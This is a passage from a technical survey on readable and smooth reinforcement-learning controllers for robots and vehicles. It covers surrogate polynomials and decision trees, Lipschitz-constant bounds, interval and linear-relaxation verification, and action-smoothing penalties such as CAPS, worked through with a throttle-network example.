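A surrogate can also hide the sensitivity an inspector is looking for. In *SINDy-RL*, Zolman, Fasel and colleagues (2024) fitted cubic polynomials to trained actors. For a cart that has to swing a hanging pole upright, a polynomial with at most 55 coefficients performed about as well as a network with 4,674 parameters, and its commands were smoother. This is an improvement if the engineer installs the polynomial, but if the network stays in use, the engineer has inspected a smoother controller than the one running the machine.

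On a second task, the polynomial's smoothness made it perform worse than the actor network. The network reduced the drag on a cylinder in flowing fluid by turning the cylinder back and forth. It had learned to switch almost directly between full power in one direction and full power in the other, with only a thin band of states in between. The polynomial made this band too wide and reduced drag by about 3.7 per cent, compared with 8.7 per cent for the network. The polynomial's commands then took the flow into states that were rare in the data used to fit it, where it was even less reliable.

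### Training a readable policy from the start

There is a good argument for running the readable policy on the machine instead of using it as a surrogate for the network, because any surrogate that doesn't match the network exactly is wrong somewhere, possibly in a dangerous state, and an exact match would make the network unnecessary. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Growable and Interpretable Neural Control with Online Continual Learning*, add that large opaque networks are hard to verify or modify after training. Their controller for a six-legged robot is still a neural network, but each part has an assigned function. Each ring of units represents one skill, and the units in the ring represent successive stages of a step. The physical robot learned to walk, climb slopes and bounce within an hour.

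Other methods replace the actor with a formula. *HypEMBER* (2026) describes a version of TD3 in which the critics remain deep networks and the actor becomes a sparse polynomial,

a = Σₖ zₖ ξₖ θₖ(s).

Each θₖ is a candidate term, such as the product of two velocities, ξₖ is its coefficient, and zₖ is a switch that is either 0 or 1. Training sets the coefficients and the switches, so the finished policy contains only a few terms. However, the number of candidates grows rapidly with the number of inputs. Five inputs give 55 terms up to the third power, which is where the figure for the swinging pole comes from. The 48 inputs of the blind ANYmal controller would give 20,824 for each of its twelve joints, more than twice the number of weights and constants in the modest network. Zolman and colleagues name this growth as a main obstacle to using their method on systems with many dimensions.

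A language model can propose the terms instead. In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), the model writes short Python expressions for quantities such as body posture, the difference between two legs or a regular rhythm, and a random search fits the weights that turn their values into torques. The controller then runs without the language model. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) takes a similar approach and reports policies with orders of magnitude fewer parameters than neural policies for the same tasks.

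Decision trees are harder to train directly, because a small change to a threshold usually changes no action at all and so gives the learning algorithm no direction. Yang (2026), in *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, uses soft splits. A soft split sends an observation x to the left branch with weight

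g = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w·x − c)))

and to the right with weight 1 − g, and the output blends the results from both branches. The drawback is that w·x can mix every input, which makes a single split as hard to read as a unit in a network. Yang therefore rewards splits that put most of their weight on a few inputs. In a pole-balancing task with four inputs, a measure of this concentration rose from 0.13 to 0.72, on a scale from 0 for equal weights to 1 for a single input, and the policy still succeeded in every test. By Yang's formula, a split with those values uses the equivalent of 2.9 and 1.3 inputs. The control experiments cover only this task and a small maze game, with two random seeds each.

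### What readability costs

The usual reply is that readable policies perform worse on hard tasks. HalfCheetah allows a rough comparison:

| Controller | Form | Return |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 actor in the phase study by Yasui and colleagues | network with two layers of 256 units | 9,668 |
| PPO actor of Bastani and colleagues | neural network | 4,189 |
| Tree fitted to that PPO actor | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 |
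| Controller of Ahmed and colleagues | written features with fitted weights | 3,959 |

The studies used different training budgets and probably different versions of the simulator, so small differences in score mean nothing. The tree came within 5 per cent of its teacher's score, but the teacher scored less than half as much as the TD3 actor, which is a large enough gap to be informative. Kohler and colleagues report that some fairly readable policies solve HalfCheetah, but they set the threshold for solving it at 3,000. A tree with 9,757 nodes is readable only in that a person can follow one path through it.

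On simpler tasks, readable policies lose little or no reward. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) used SAC to train trees that beat neural networks by about 2 per cent on a lunar landing task and 3 per cent on a two-legged walker with 24 inputs. Kohler and colleagues fitted about 40,000 policies to imitate experts and found that no type of policy was best on every task. The best compromise between reward and readability was a small network on one landing task and a tree on Pong. On the simulated robots, the imitators did worse on average than their experts. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be.

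A readable controller's failure on a hard task doesn't always mean that its form is too weak. Ahmed and colleagues' controller for the simulated Humanoid scored 473, less than the 512 it received just for staying upright, and typically ended up slightly behind its starting point. But Mania and colleagues used the same kind of random search to find high-scoring linear policies for the Humanoid, so a simple formula, though one with thousands of coefficients, can control this body very well. The evidence supports the view that readable controllers perform worse on robots with many inputs and demanding performance targets, but it doesn't show how much of the loss better training could recover. Where the loss is real, it also matters for safety, because being able to read a controller doesn't make a robot that falls more often any safer.

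### A tree jumps at every split

Even a policy that is short, readable and successful can be extremely sensitive. Suppose a decision tree with one easily read rule replaces the throttle network. The tree opens the throttle fully if the measured speed is more than 0.05 metres per second below the requested speed, and otherwise closes it. When the requested speed is 20 metres per second, the tree closes the throttle at a measured speed of 19.951 and opens it fully at 19.949. Over the same interval, the throttle network's output moves only from 0.49 to 0.51.

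More splits make the jumps smaller. With ten evenly spaced splits, the throttle would open in steps of one tenth. But the tree would be longer, and the number of splits grows quickly on a robot with dozens of inputs, so making a tree smoother also makes it harder to read.

Soft splits remove the jump, but the controller can still be very sensitive. If a single soft split blends a closed and a fully open throttle according to the shortfall in speed, with w = 1, the steepest slope is α/4. That slope is 10 per metre per second when α is 40, the same as the throttle network's, and 1,000 when α is 4,000, which would be hard to distinguish from a jump on a real car.

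The states where a decision tree is sensitive are easy to find. For any state, a computer can find the distance to the nearest state with a different action by checking the boundaries of each endpoint. Bastani and colleagues did this for their 769-node Pong tree at five random states, taking under three seconds for each, and found distances between 0.5 and 2.8 in the game's units. The distance is zero at a split between two different actions, no matter how well the tree plays.

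## Measuring how sharply the action responds to the state

An engineer checking the sensitivity of a ReLU network needs to measure how steeply its output changes with its input, because the network, unlike a decision tree, has no jumps to look for. The measures in use can give very different values for the same network.

### Derivatives, ratios and budgets

The *Jacobian* of an actor is a table of the gradients used in input attribution, with one row for each action and one column for each input. For a ReLU network, it is the coefficient table A of the current linear region. The throttle network has one action and two inputs, so its Jacobian is a single row. This row is (10, −10) when the measured speed is up to 0.1 metres per second below the requested speed, and (0, 0) otherwise.

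On the boundary between two regions, the network has no single derivative. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) uses a standard extension, the set of all weighted averages of the neighbouring Jacobians. When the two speeds are equal, for example, this set contains every row from (0, 0) to (10, −10). Ordinary software can return the wrong derivative at boundary points. The function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but the widely used library PyTorch returns a slope of 2 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that almost every choice of weights avoids such errors.

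The *Lipschitz constant* describes a whole region instead of one point. It is the largest value of

‖π(x) − π(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖

over all pairs of different observations x and y in the region, where π is the policy and ‖·‖ is a measure of size. (Strictly, it is the smallest number that no such ratio exceeds.) The constant is *global* if the region contains every possible observation and *local* if it is a neighbourhood of one observation. A common measure of size is the maximum norm, the largest change in any one component. If the requested speed rises by d and the measured speed falls by d, the change has size d in this norm, but the shortfall in speed grows by 2d and the throttle opens by up to 20d. The global constant is therefore 20. The Jacobian gives the same answer, because in the maximum norm the constant is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, here 10 + 10.

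An engineer who knows how accurate the sensors are can ask a more direct question: how much could an error of that size change the action? Zhang and colleagues use the largest change in action within a perturbation budget ε,

Δ(s) = max ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖,

where the maximum is over all observations ŝ whose components each lie within ε of those of the true state s. This change is never more than the local Lipschitz constant times ε, but it can be much less.

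Suppose the measured speed is 0.15 metres per second below the requested speed, and each of the two numbers may be wrong by 0.05. The throttle is fully open and the Jacobian is zero, which is as misleading here as it was for input attribution. Errors in opposite directions can reduce the apparent shortfall to 0.05 and close the throttle halfway, so Δ is 0.5. The local Lipschitz constant is 20, because the neighbourhood reaches into the steep region. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, define the local constant differently, keeping one of the two observations being compared fixed at the true state, which gives 0.5/0.05 = 10 here.

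### Units, scaling and direction

The constant of 20 is measured in full throttle openings per metre per second. The same network has a constant of 5.6 if speed is in kilometres per hour, or 2,000 if speed is in metres per second and throttle position is a percentage. A Lipschitz constant therefore can't show whether a controller is steep unless its units are given.

Most actors receive scaled observations, which changes the constant again. If the training program divides both speeds by a typical spread of 5 metres per second, the constant becomes 100. A budget of 0.05 in scaled units then allows an error of 0.25 metres per second, more than enough to take the throttle from closed to fully open. Zhang and colleagues set their budgets on scaled observations, with ε = 0.05 for a simulated two-legged walker and 0.2 for the four-legged Ant. Scaling lets one budget cover both positions and velocities,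 but it allows large errors in quantities that vary a lot and only tiny errors in quantities that hardly vary, however accurate the real sensors are.

The constant also depends on the norm. In the Euclidean norm, the throttle network's constant is 10√2, or about 14.1. For a network with 48 inputs and one action, the constant in the maximum norm can be up to √48 (about 6.9) times the Euclidean one.

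Direction can matter more than size. He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, translate an actor's Jacobian into the stiffness of a robot's joints. As on ANYmal, the actor sets the target angle for a PD controller at each joint. For a single joint, the resulting stiffness is approximately

K = Kp(1 − αJ),

where Kp is the PD controller's gain (its torque per radian of distance from the target), α is the factor that converts the network's output into an angle, and J is the derivative of that output with respect to the joint's own position. Suppose Kp is 100 newton-metres per radian and α is 0.25. An actor that ignores the joint's position has J = 0, so the stiffness is 100. If J is 2 and someone pushes the joint, the target moves half as far in the same direction and the stiffness is only 50. If J is −2, the target moves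 the opposite way and the stiffness is 150. These last two actors are equally steep, but one yields to a push and the other resists it. He and Nakamura point out that a limit on the size of the Jacobian alone can only bring the stiffness closer to that of the PD controller. A robot that should be softer than that needs an actor that responds to its joint positions.

### Steep, discontinuous and noisy actors

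A discontinuous controller has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its action jumps by a fixed amount between observations on either side of a discontinuity, however close together they are. A network of ReLU or tanh units is continuous and has a finite constant, though it may be very large. The difference can disappear in practice. If the requested and measured speeds both come in steps of 0.1 metres per second, the throttle network outputs only 0 or 1, and nobody could tell it from a decision tree by watching the car.

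Processing the network's output can also introduce a discontinuity. Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, trained an actor with PPO to balance a pole on a cart, then rounded its output to a set of fixed levels. The rounded controller has no Lipschitz constant, but its actions still fall within a definite range for any given perturbation budget. Wang and colleagues used such ranges to prove limits on the pole's angle, so a jump in the action doesn't by itself rule out a proof.

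Exploration noise changes the action even when the observation stays the same. If the noise on the throttle has a standard deviation of 0.1, two actions for the same observation differ by about 0.11 on average. Someone who compared single actions at speeds 0.001 metres per second apart would therefore calculate a ratio of over 100 from noise alone. Comparing mean actions instead measures the sensitivity of the network itself.

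Researchers sometimes compare whole action distributions instead. Zhang and colleagues calculate that two Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means a small distance d apart differ by about √(2/π) · d/σ. Doubling σ halves this difference, even though the mean action still responds just as sharply to the state.

Jitter in the recorded actions doesn't measure steepness either. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) distinguishes smoothness between similar states from smoothness over time. Measures of smoothness over time compare consecutive actions without accounting for how far the state moved between them. A runner's torques may have to change a lot in the time step when its foot hits the ground, even if its actor is not steep.

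### Bounds from below and above

The throttle network is small enough for a person to calculate its constant exactly. For a larger actor, engineers can usually calculate only a lower or upper bound.

A search gives a lower bound. A program tries many observations within the budget and records the largest change in action it finds, though a larger one may exist. The program can follow the gradient instead of guessing at random, but Zhang and colleagues note that the squared change in action has zero gradient at the true observation, so a search that starts there never moves. They fix this by adding a little random noise to each step. Jordan and Dimakis tested random search on small networks that distinguish handwritten ones from sevens, and the steepest slope it found was on average 42 per cent below the true local constant.

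The simplest upper bound is the product of the layers' norms. In the throttle network, each hidden unit has weights of 10 and −10, so the first layer can multiply a change by 20. The output is the first unit minus the second, so the second layer can double a change. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the bound is 20 × 2 = 40, twice the true constant. It is too high because the second layer doubles a change only when the hidden units move in opposite directions, and in this network they always move in the same direction.

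This error usually gets worse in larger networks. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) uses semidefinite programming, an optimisation method, to replace the product with a tighter bound that accounts for how the layers interact.

*Interval propagation* bounds the action directly. It gives every input a range and works out the range of each later quantity in turn. Suppose x1 = 0.05 and x2 = 0. Only the difference matters, so this is the same as requesting 20.05 metres per second at a measured speed of 20. The throttle is half open. With ε = 0.01, the steps are

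x1 is in [0.04, 0.06] and x2 is in [−0.01, 0.01]
z = 10(x1 − x2) is in [0.3, 0.7]
ReLU(z) is in [0.3, 0.7]
ReLU(z − 1) is 0
a is in [0.3, 0.7]

This range is exact. With ε = 0.05, the same method gives

z is in [−0.5, 1.5]
ReLU(z) is in [0, 1.5]
ReLU(z − 1) is in [0, 0.5]
a is in [0 − 0.5, 1.5 − 0] = [−0.5, 1.5]

The throttle can only be between 0 and 1, but the method computes a wider range because it subtracts the second unit's largest value from the first unit's smallest. Both units depend on z and can't take those values at the same time. The computed range is therefore an over-approximation, which contains every possible action and some impossible ones.

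*Linear relaxation* keeps track of part of this dependence. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input v of a unit lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the upper line is u(v − l)/(u − l), and the lower line can be any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1. For ε = 0.05, the first unit is then at most 0.75z + 0.375. With a slope of 0.75, the lower line for the second unit is 0.75(z − 1). Subtracting gives

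a ≤ 0.75z + 0.375 − 0.75(z − 1) = 1.125.

The z cancels, which couldn't happen with intervals. A similar calculation gives a ≥ −0.125, so the range shrinks from [−0.5, 1.5] to [−0.125, 1.125]. The slope matters because lower lines with a slope of 0 or 1 would give the interval result again.

*Branch and bound* removes the remaining error by splitting the problem. Two hidden units are undecided here, meaning that they are on for some observations within the budget and off for others. Splitting on both gives the three activation patterns from the earlier table:

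| Pattern | Range of z | Formula | Range of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | −0.5 to 0 | a = 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 to 1 | a = z | 0 to 1 |
| 11 | 1 to 1.5 | a = z − (z − 1) = 1 | 1 |

Together these give exactly [0, 1]. Besides splitting, the program has to use each region's own formula, in which the two occurrences of z cancel. With splitting alone, intervals would still give [0.5, 1.5] for the last pattern, because they treat the two units separately.

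The same methods can bound Lipschitz constants. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies linear relaxation to the calculation of the Jacobian. The method then repeatedly splits the piece with the loosest bound on an undecided unit, and it can stop at any time with a valid upper bound. For a test network with 32 units in each hidden layer, the true constant was 12.13. Linear relaxation gave 12.28, while the product of layer norms was 24.31. With 128 units per layer, an exact solver had only reached an upper bound of 457 after 1,000 seconds. Linear relaxation reached 35.7 in seven seconds, and a minute of splitting reduced this to 28.7. These networks were not controllers, but some actors are a similar size.

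No known method is both exact and fast for every network. Jordan and Dimakis report that calculating the global constant in the Euclidean norm is NP-hard, so the running time of every known exact method can grow very quickly with the size of the network. They also prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no fast method can guarantee even a good approximation in the maximum norm. In the worst case, an exact method has to consider an exponential number of activation patterns. The calculation can still be tractable for a particular actor, since many of its units may stay on or off throughout a small budget.

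Even an exact Lipschitz constant can give poor guarantees. If both speeds could be wrong by half a metre per second, the constant of 20 would allow the throttle to change by 10, although it can't change by more than 1. Wang and colleagues used a linear model of their cart and pole to compare a method based on a Lipschitz constant with direct bounds on the network's output. The Lipschitz method could certify errors of up to 0.014 degrees in the measured pole angle. The direct bounds certified errors up to 5.3 times as large, even though the comparison favoured the Lipschitz method by using an estimate of the constant that could be too low but not too high.

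### When a steep response is right

A controller can also respond too weakly to changes in the state. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a controller's Lipschitz bound must be large enough to provide control authority, the ability to act strongly enough to keep the system under control.

A one-number system illustrates this. Let the deviation x grow by 20 per cent per step if nothing acts on it, so that

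next x = 1.2x − 0.1a.

The controller sets a = K(x + e), where e is a measurement error of at most ε. Each step then multiplies the old deviation by 1.2 − 0.1K and adds an error of up to 0.1Kε. Starting from zero, the worst possible sequence of errors has the following effect:

| Steepness K | Multiplier per step | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 1 or more | no limit |
| 2.2 | 0.98 | 11ε |
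| 12 | 0 | 1.2ε |
| 21 | −0.9 | 21ε |
| 22 or more | −1 or less | no limit |

The controller with K = 12 is more than five times as steep as the one with K = 2.2, but with K = 12 measurement errors disturb the system only about a ninth as much. No controller, linear or nonlinear, can stabilise this system if its Lipschitz constant is below 2, because any two nearby deviations move further apart at every step. The safe range of steepness depends on the numbers 1.2 and 0.1, which describe the system, not the controller.

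Sometimes the best controller is discontinuous. Suppose a stationary cart can accelerate or brake at 1 metre per second squared and must stop at a mark 4 metres away as quickly as possible. It should accelerate fully for 2 metres and then brake fully for 2 metres, which takes 4 seconds. Any gradual transition between the two would take longer. The optimal rule is to accelerate while v²/2 is less than the remaining distance, where v is the speed, and to brake otherwise. At 2 metres per second, the action flips from full acceleration to full braking as the remaining distance falls below 2 metres. The drag-reducing actor that Zolman and colleagues studied had learned a similar on-off pattern, which its smoother surrogate could not match.

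The cart's rule is infinitely steep at the switch, but a small error has mild consequences. If the measured distance is always 1 centimetre too long, the cart brakes slightly late and stops 1 centimetre past the mark, which is harmless unless there is a wall there.

A vehicle that has to choose a side of an obstacle also needs an abrupt response. Suppose a post stands in the middle of the road, and the actor outputs the sideways position at which the vehicle will pass it. Any value between −1 and 1 metre means a collision. If the vehicle passes on the left when it starts far left and on the right when it starts far right, a continuous actor must output every value in between for some starting position. With a Lipschitz constant of L, the band of starting positions that lead to a collision is at least 2/L metres wide. The band is at least 20 centimetres wide if L is 10 but can be as narrow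 as 2 millimetres if L is 1,000, so a steeper actor can be safer. A continuous actor can avoid the problem only if the vehicle always passes on the same side or can stop.

A steep response is still risky near the dividing line. If the actor chooses a side again at every step, measurement noise could make the vehicle swerve left and right until it hits the post. Having the actor remember which side it chose would prevent this, but flattening the response would not.

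These cases support two warnings from the robustness literature. Kwak and Hwang point out that a global Lipschitz constant can't suit every region, so imposing one may rule out the best policy. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a policy with a large constant isn't necessarily fragile.

### When sensitivity is unsafe

High sensitivity is unsafe if the machine can reach a state where realistic sensor errors would lead to harm that correct observations would have avoided. This depends on the actor network, but also on where the machine goes, how accurate its sensors are, how it responds to a wrong action, and how much room it has to recover.

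Some guarantees try to include the machine's response. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a deterministic policy and a small enough budget, measurement errors reduce the expected return by at most

Lε/(1 − γ) · (L_r + γ R_max L_P/(1 − γ)).

Here L is the policy's local Lipschitz constant, γ is the discount factor and R_max is the largest possible reward. L_r and L_P measure how sharply the reward and the probabilities of the next state respond to the state and action. The formula depends on the right quantities, but it is very pessimistic. With γ = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100 R_max, and the second term alone exceeds that unless L · ε · L_P is below about 0.01. The bound also fails for a deterministic simulator, because it treats any two distinct next states as completely different, however close they are. Because the formula bounds lost reward, it bounds danger only if the reward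 accounts for that danger.

The machine's response to the controller's actions is also hard to measure. The heating study estimates it from recorded data by comparing pairs of similar states in which the controller took different actions and keeping the largest ratio of effect to action. Because this method searches only the recorded data, it can miss the worst case, even though the study's bound on the network itself is a true upper bound.

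The timing of the errors matters as well. Wang and colleagues fed their pole-balancing network random errors of up to 0.07 degrees for a million steps, and the pole never deviated by more than about 0.07 degrees. Errors of the same maximum size, timed to match the natural rhythm of the cart and pole, moved the pole by 0.44 degrees.

By this standard, the throttle network is safe in some cars and unsafe in others. If the speedometer reads 0.1 metres per second too low, the throttle can be fully open when it should be closed, but it closes once the measured speed reaches the requested speed. A car that responds immediately therefore exceeds the requested speed by at most about 0.1 metres per second. If the engine responds a second late, the throttle is in effect set by a speed that is a second out of date. In a car that gains 3 metres per second every second, this amounts to a measurement error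 of 3 metres per second, and the car can overshoot by about that much.

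## Why training produces abrupt policies, and how to smooth them

Training often produces an actor that is much steeper than its task requires. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this on a simple tracking task whose best controller is easy to write down. A number c has to follow a goal g. At each step, the actor receives the error s = g − c, and the program adds the actor's action a to c. The ideal action is a = s, which removes the whole error in one step. Plotted against the error, this action is a straight line with a slope of 1.

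The task has simple dynamics and no noise, yet TD3 and the other algorithms tested learned something close to an on-off rule, with a large positive action for almost any positive error and a large negative action for almost any negative one. This made the system oscillate constantly around the goal. The same problem occurs in larger systems. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (Li and van Kampen, 2025) cites learned controllers for a model of the F-16 fighter, a quadrotor drone and a docking spacecraft, all of which can switch rapidly back and forth when the tracking error is close to zero.

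The on-off rule is bad even at tracking. Suppose actions can range from −1 to 1 and the error is 0.3. The rule adds 1, which changes the error to −0.7, then subtracts 1, which changes it back to 0.3, and so on. The error averages 0.5 in size, whereas the ideal, smooth rule has no error after the first step. Even a reward that counts only tracking error is therefore higher for the smooth rule. Mysore and colleagues suspect that the oscillation appears early in training and acts as a local optimum that the algorithm fails to leave.

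For larger tasks, they measure jerkiness with the score

Sm = 2/(n fₛ) · Σᵢ Mᵢ fᵢ,

where Mᵢ is the strength of the frequency fᵢ in the recorded actions, n is the number of frequencies and fₛ is the sampling rate. Fast oscillations raise the score, so lower is smoother. Scores from different tasks are not comparable. Those from this paper are in thousandths below.

### Where the abruptness comes from

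Most rewards ignore smoothness. The Humanoid reward, for example, subtracts 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques. Squaring removes the sign, so a joint that alternates between full torque forwards and backwards at every step loses as much reward as one that holds full torque. Mysore and colleagues also found that networks seem more prone to abrupt behaviour when they act much faster than the machine can respond. A likely reason is that the machine averages out the actions. A motor that switches between off and full power 500 times a second moves a heavy limb much as steady half power would, so the task reward barely changes.

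Adding a smoothness term to the reward helps. In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) compared two reward-based methods on a simulated humanoid. The average rate of change of the upper body's actions was 4.57 with a basic penalty on changes of action and 1.72 with what they call smoothness rewards. But the actor can still sacrifice smoothness for reward elsewhere. They argue that on harder terrain, the reward for following the commanded speed outweighs a fixed smoothness penalty, and the motion gradually gets rougher. Neuroflight, an earlier learned quadrotor controller, had rewards heavily engineered for smooth control, but Mysore and colleagues measured a score of 3.23 for it in simulation, compared with 0.29 for a conventional PID controller (a PD controller with an extra term for accumulated error).

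In some tasks the best actions lie at the limits of the motors, as with the cart that must stop at a mark as quickly as possible. Suppose that in a given state the expected return depends on the action a as Q = Q₀ + g·a, where g varies with the state. The best action is then the largest allowed if g is positive and the smallest if g is negative, so it jumps between the limits when g changes sign. If the reward also subtracts λa², the best action becomes g/(2λ), clipped to the limits. It now changes continuously with g, but steeply if λ is small. For example, the slope between the limits is 10 when λ = 0.05.

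Simulators can make abrupt actions look better than they are. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, point out that many simulated motors change their torque instantly, which real motors can't do. They trained an actor without any smoothing for TOCABI, a 1.8-metre, 100-kilogram humanoid. In simulation it followed speed commands at least as well as the smoothed actors. On the real robot it vibrated and failed to walk in all three tests, even though training had varied the masses and motor constants and delayed the actions by 2 to 10 milliseconds. This is consistent with unrealistic simulated motors causing the failure but doesn't prove it, because the real robot also differed from the simulated one in other ways.

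Errors in the critic could also make a policy abrupt, because DDPG and its relatives train the actor by following the slope of the critic's estimate. Suppose the true return from action a in state s is −0.05(a − s)², so the best action is s and a wrong action lowers the return only slightly. If the critic adds an error of 0.05a, which is at most 0.05 in size for actions between −1 and 1, its estimate peaks at s + 0.5. If the error in a neighbouring state is −0.05a, the estimate there peaks at s − 0.5. The actor then learns to change its action by about one unit between two almost identical states.

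Mysore and colleagues cite earlier research to support this explanation but don't test it. In their results, TD3's policies were no smoother overall than DDPG's, even though TD3 corrects DDPG's overestimated returns. On Pendulum, where the actor swings up a rod and holds it upright, the smoothness scores were 43.9 for TD3 and 47.6 for DDPG. On a lunar landing task, they were 37.9 and 34.9. So if critic errors are responsible, overestimation is probably not the main one.

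The last proposed cause is a lack of experience. Training does little to shape an actor's response to states it rarely visits, so the network can be steep there without penalty. The best evidence comes from the drone experiments, in which Mysore and colleagues smoothed some actors only by training them to keep successive actions similar. These actors scored 0.056 in simulation and 1.10 on the real drone, about 20 times as much, while the PID controller's score rose only from 0.29 to 0.4. The networks were smoother than the PID controller in simulated flights but rougher in real ones, where noise and unfamiliar dynamics led to other states.

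### Randomness during training

PPO and SAC, which train stochastic actors, often produce smoother policies than DDPG and TD3. On Pendulum, PPO scored 9.29 and SAC 9.32, where lower is smoother, about a fifth of the other two scores. Mysore and colleagues suggest that random actions help by exploring the states and actions more thoroughly. But SAC had the worst score of the four on Reacher, where an arm has to touch a target, and many of PPO's actors had not learned Pendulum, since their average return was −669, against about −150 for the others.

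Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effect of randomness more directly. They trained PPO actors to control two chaotic systems, the Lorenz equations and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. They used an entropy bonus, the reward for randomness that SAC also uses, at five strengths including zero, with ten actors for each strength. The bonus shrank to zero over the first quarter of training. After training, they added noise to the observations and measured the relative increase in the cost function. The actors had never encountered this noise before.

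On the Lorenz system, actors trained with a larger entropy bonus tended to lose less performance to noise. On the other system, increasing the bonus helped up to a point, but the largest bonus made the actors more sensitive to noise again. The product of the layers' norms, an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, followed the same pattern in both systems.

All the actors spent the last three quarters of training on the same objective, so the early randomness must have affected which solution they reached. This is consistent with the suspicion that training gets stuck in an abrupt rule early on. The study also found that the policies were much less regular in some parts of the state space than in others. It did not show that the less regular parts were rarely visited, and it measured sensitivity to the network's weights, not to the observation.

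### Penalising differences between actions

Mysore and colleagues' remedy, conditioning for action policy smoothness (CAPS), leaves the reward alone and changes the objective for the actor. If J is the usual objective, the new one is

J_CAPS = J − λ_T L_T − λ_S L_S

L_T = ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖

L_S = ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄)‖, with s̄ drawn from N(s_t, σ).

The temporal penalty L_T compares the actions at two successive steps. The spatial penalty L_S compares the action in the current state with the action in a nearby state s̄, made by adding random noise of size σ to the current state. The designer bases σ on the expected sensor noise and uses the coefficients λ_T and λ_S to set how much each penalty counts. Because both penalties depend only on the actor, the algorithm can calculate exactly how each of the actor's weights affects them, without using the critic.

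In the throttle network, suppose the driver has requested 20 metres per second and the measured speed rises from 19.95 to 19.96 in one step. The throttle falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so L_T is 0.1. If the random draw for s̄ changes only the measured speed, lowering it from 19.95 to 19.94, the throttle is 0.6 and L_S is also 0.1. At a measured speed of 19.8, both penalties are zero for changes this small, because the throttle stays fully open.

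On the simple tracking task, CAPS brought the learned rule much closer to the ideal straight line. Mysore and colleagues then tested it on four standard simulated tasks with four algorithms, training 11 actors in each setting. These are the averages for TD3:

| Task | Reward without CAPS | Reward with CAPS | Score without CAPS | Score with CAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −152.7 | −172.8 | 43.9 | 5.92 |
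| Lunar landing | 271.1 | 270.3 | 37.9 | 16.7 |
| Reacher | −6.52 | −6.34 | 5.70 | 4.63 |
| Ant | 3,088 | 3,872 | 9.09 | 7.89 |

On Pendulum, CAPS lowered the smoothness score by 87 per cent (lower is smoother), but the reward was 13 per cent worse because the smoother actors took longer to reach the upright position. CAPS lowered the average smoothness score in all 16 combinations of task and algorithm. It lowered the average reward in nine and raised it in seven, including all four on Ant. Many of these differences in reward are small compared with the variation between actors.

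The hardware test used a quadrotor whose controller has to follow the rotation rates that a pilot requests. Ten actors trained with each version of the penalties produced these averages in real flight:

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight, best actor | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| PPO with temporal penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
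| PPO with spatial penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| PPO with CAPS | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

The drone drew 79 per cent less current with CAPS than with Neuroflight, which the paper reports as an "almost 80%" cut in power. But its tracking error was 79 per cent higher, though Mysore and colleagues consider an error below 10 degrees per second acceptable for flight. All ten CAPS actors could fly the drone, whereas most actors trained with the Neuroflight method could not. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of the penalties alone, since the CAPS actors also had a much simpler reward.

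CAPS encourages smoothness but does not guarantee it. It penalises the average difference in action over sampled pairs of states, so an abrupt change adds almost nothing to the penalty if few pairs span it, however large the change is. Zhang and colleagues penalise the difference at the worst nearby observation they can find instead of a random one. CAPS's temporal penalty also discourages every change of action, including those needed for control.

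### Why not filter the output?

Smoothing the network's output with a filter, as is common in classical control, leaves the network unchanged but adds delay, which can make a good controller unstable. In the tracking task, the ideal rule a = s removes the error in one step. If the program instead applies the average of the actor's last five actions, counting any before the start as zero, an initial error of 1 becomes −0.81 after five steps, 0.84 after ten and −0.88 after fifteen, and the oscillation keeps growing.

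Mysore and colleagues saw similar failures when they put filters behind a trained network on this task. Two common filter types caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused a complete loss of control. Training with the filter in place avoids the mismatch, but the actor must then also receive its recent history, because the effect of an action depends on the previous ones. Training this way worked on simple tasks but not on the drone.

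Li and van Kampen avoided the extra inputs in aircraft control by placing the filter between two networks during training. The first network outputs a target pitch rate, and the second tracks it.

### Limiting the gradient or the weights

Instead of comparing pairs of actions, a *gradient penalty* acts on the actor's slope. *DAMP* (2026), which describes a walking controller for humanoids, adds the penalty

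L_GP = average of ‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖²

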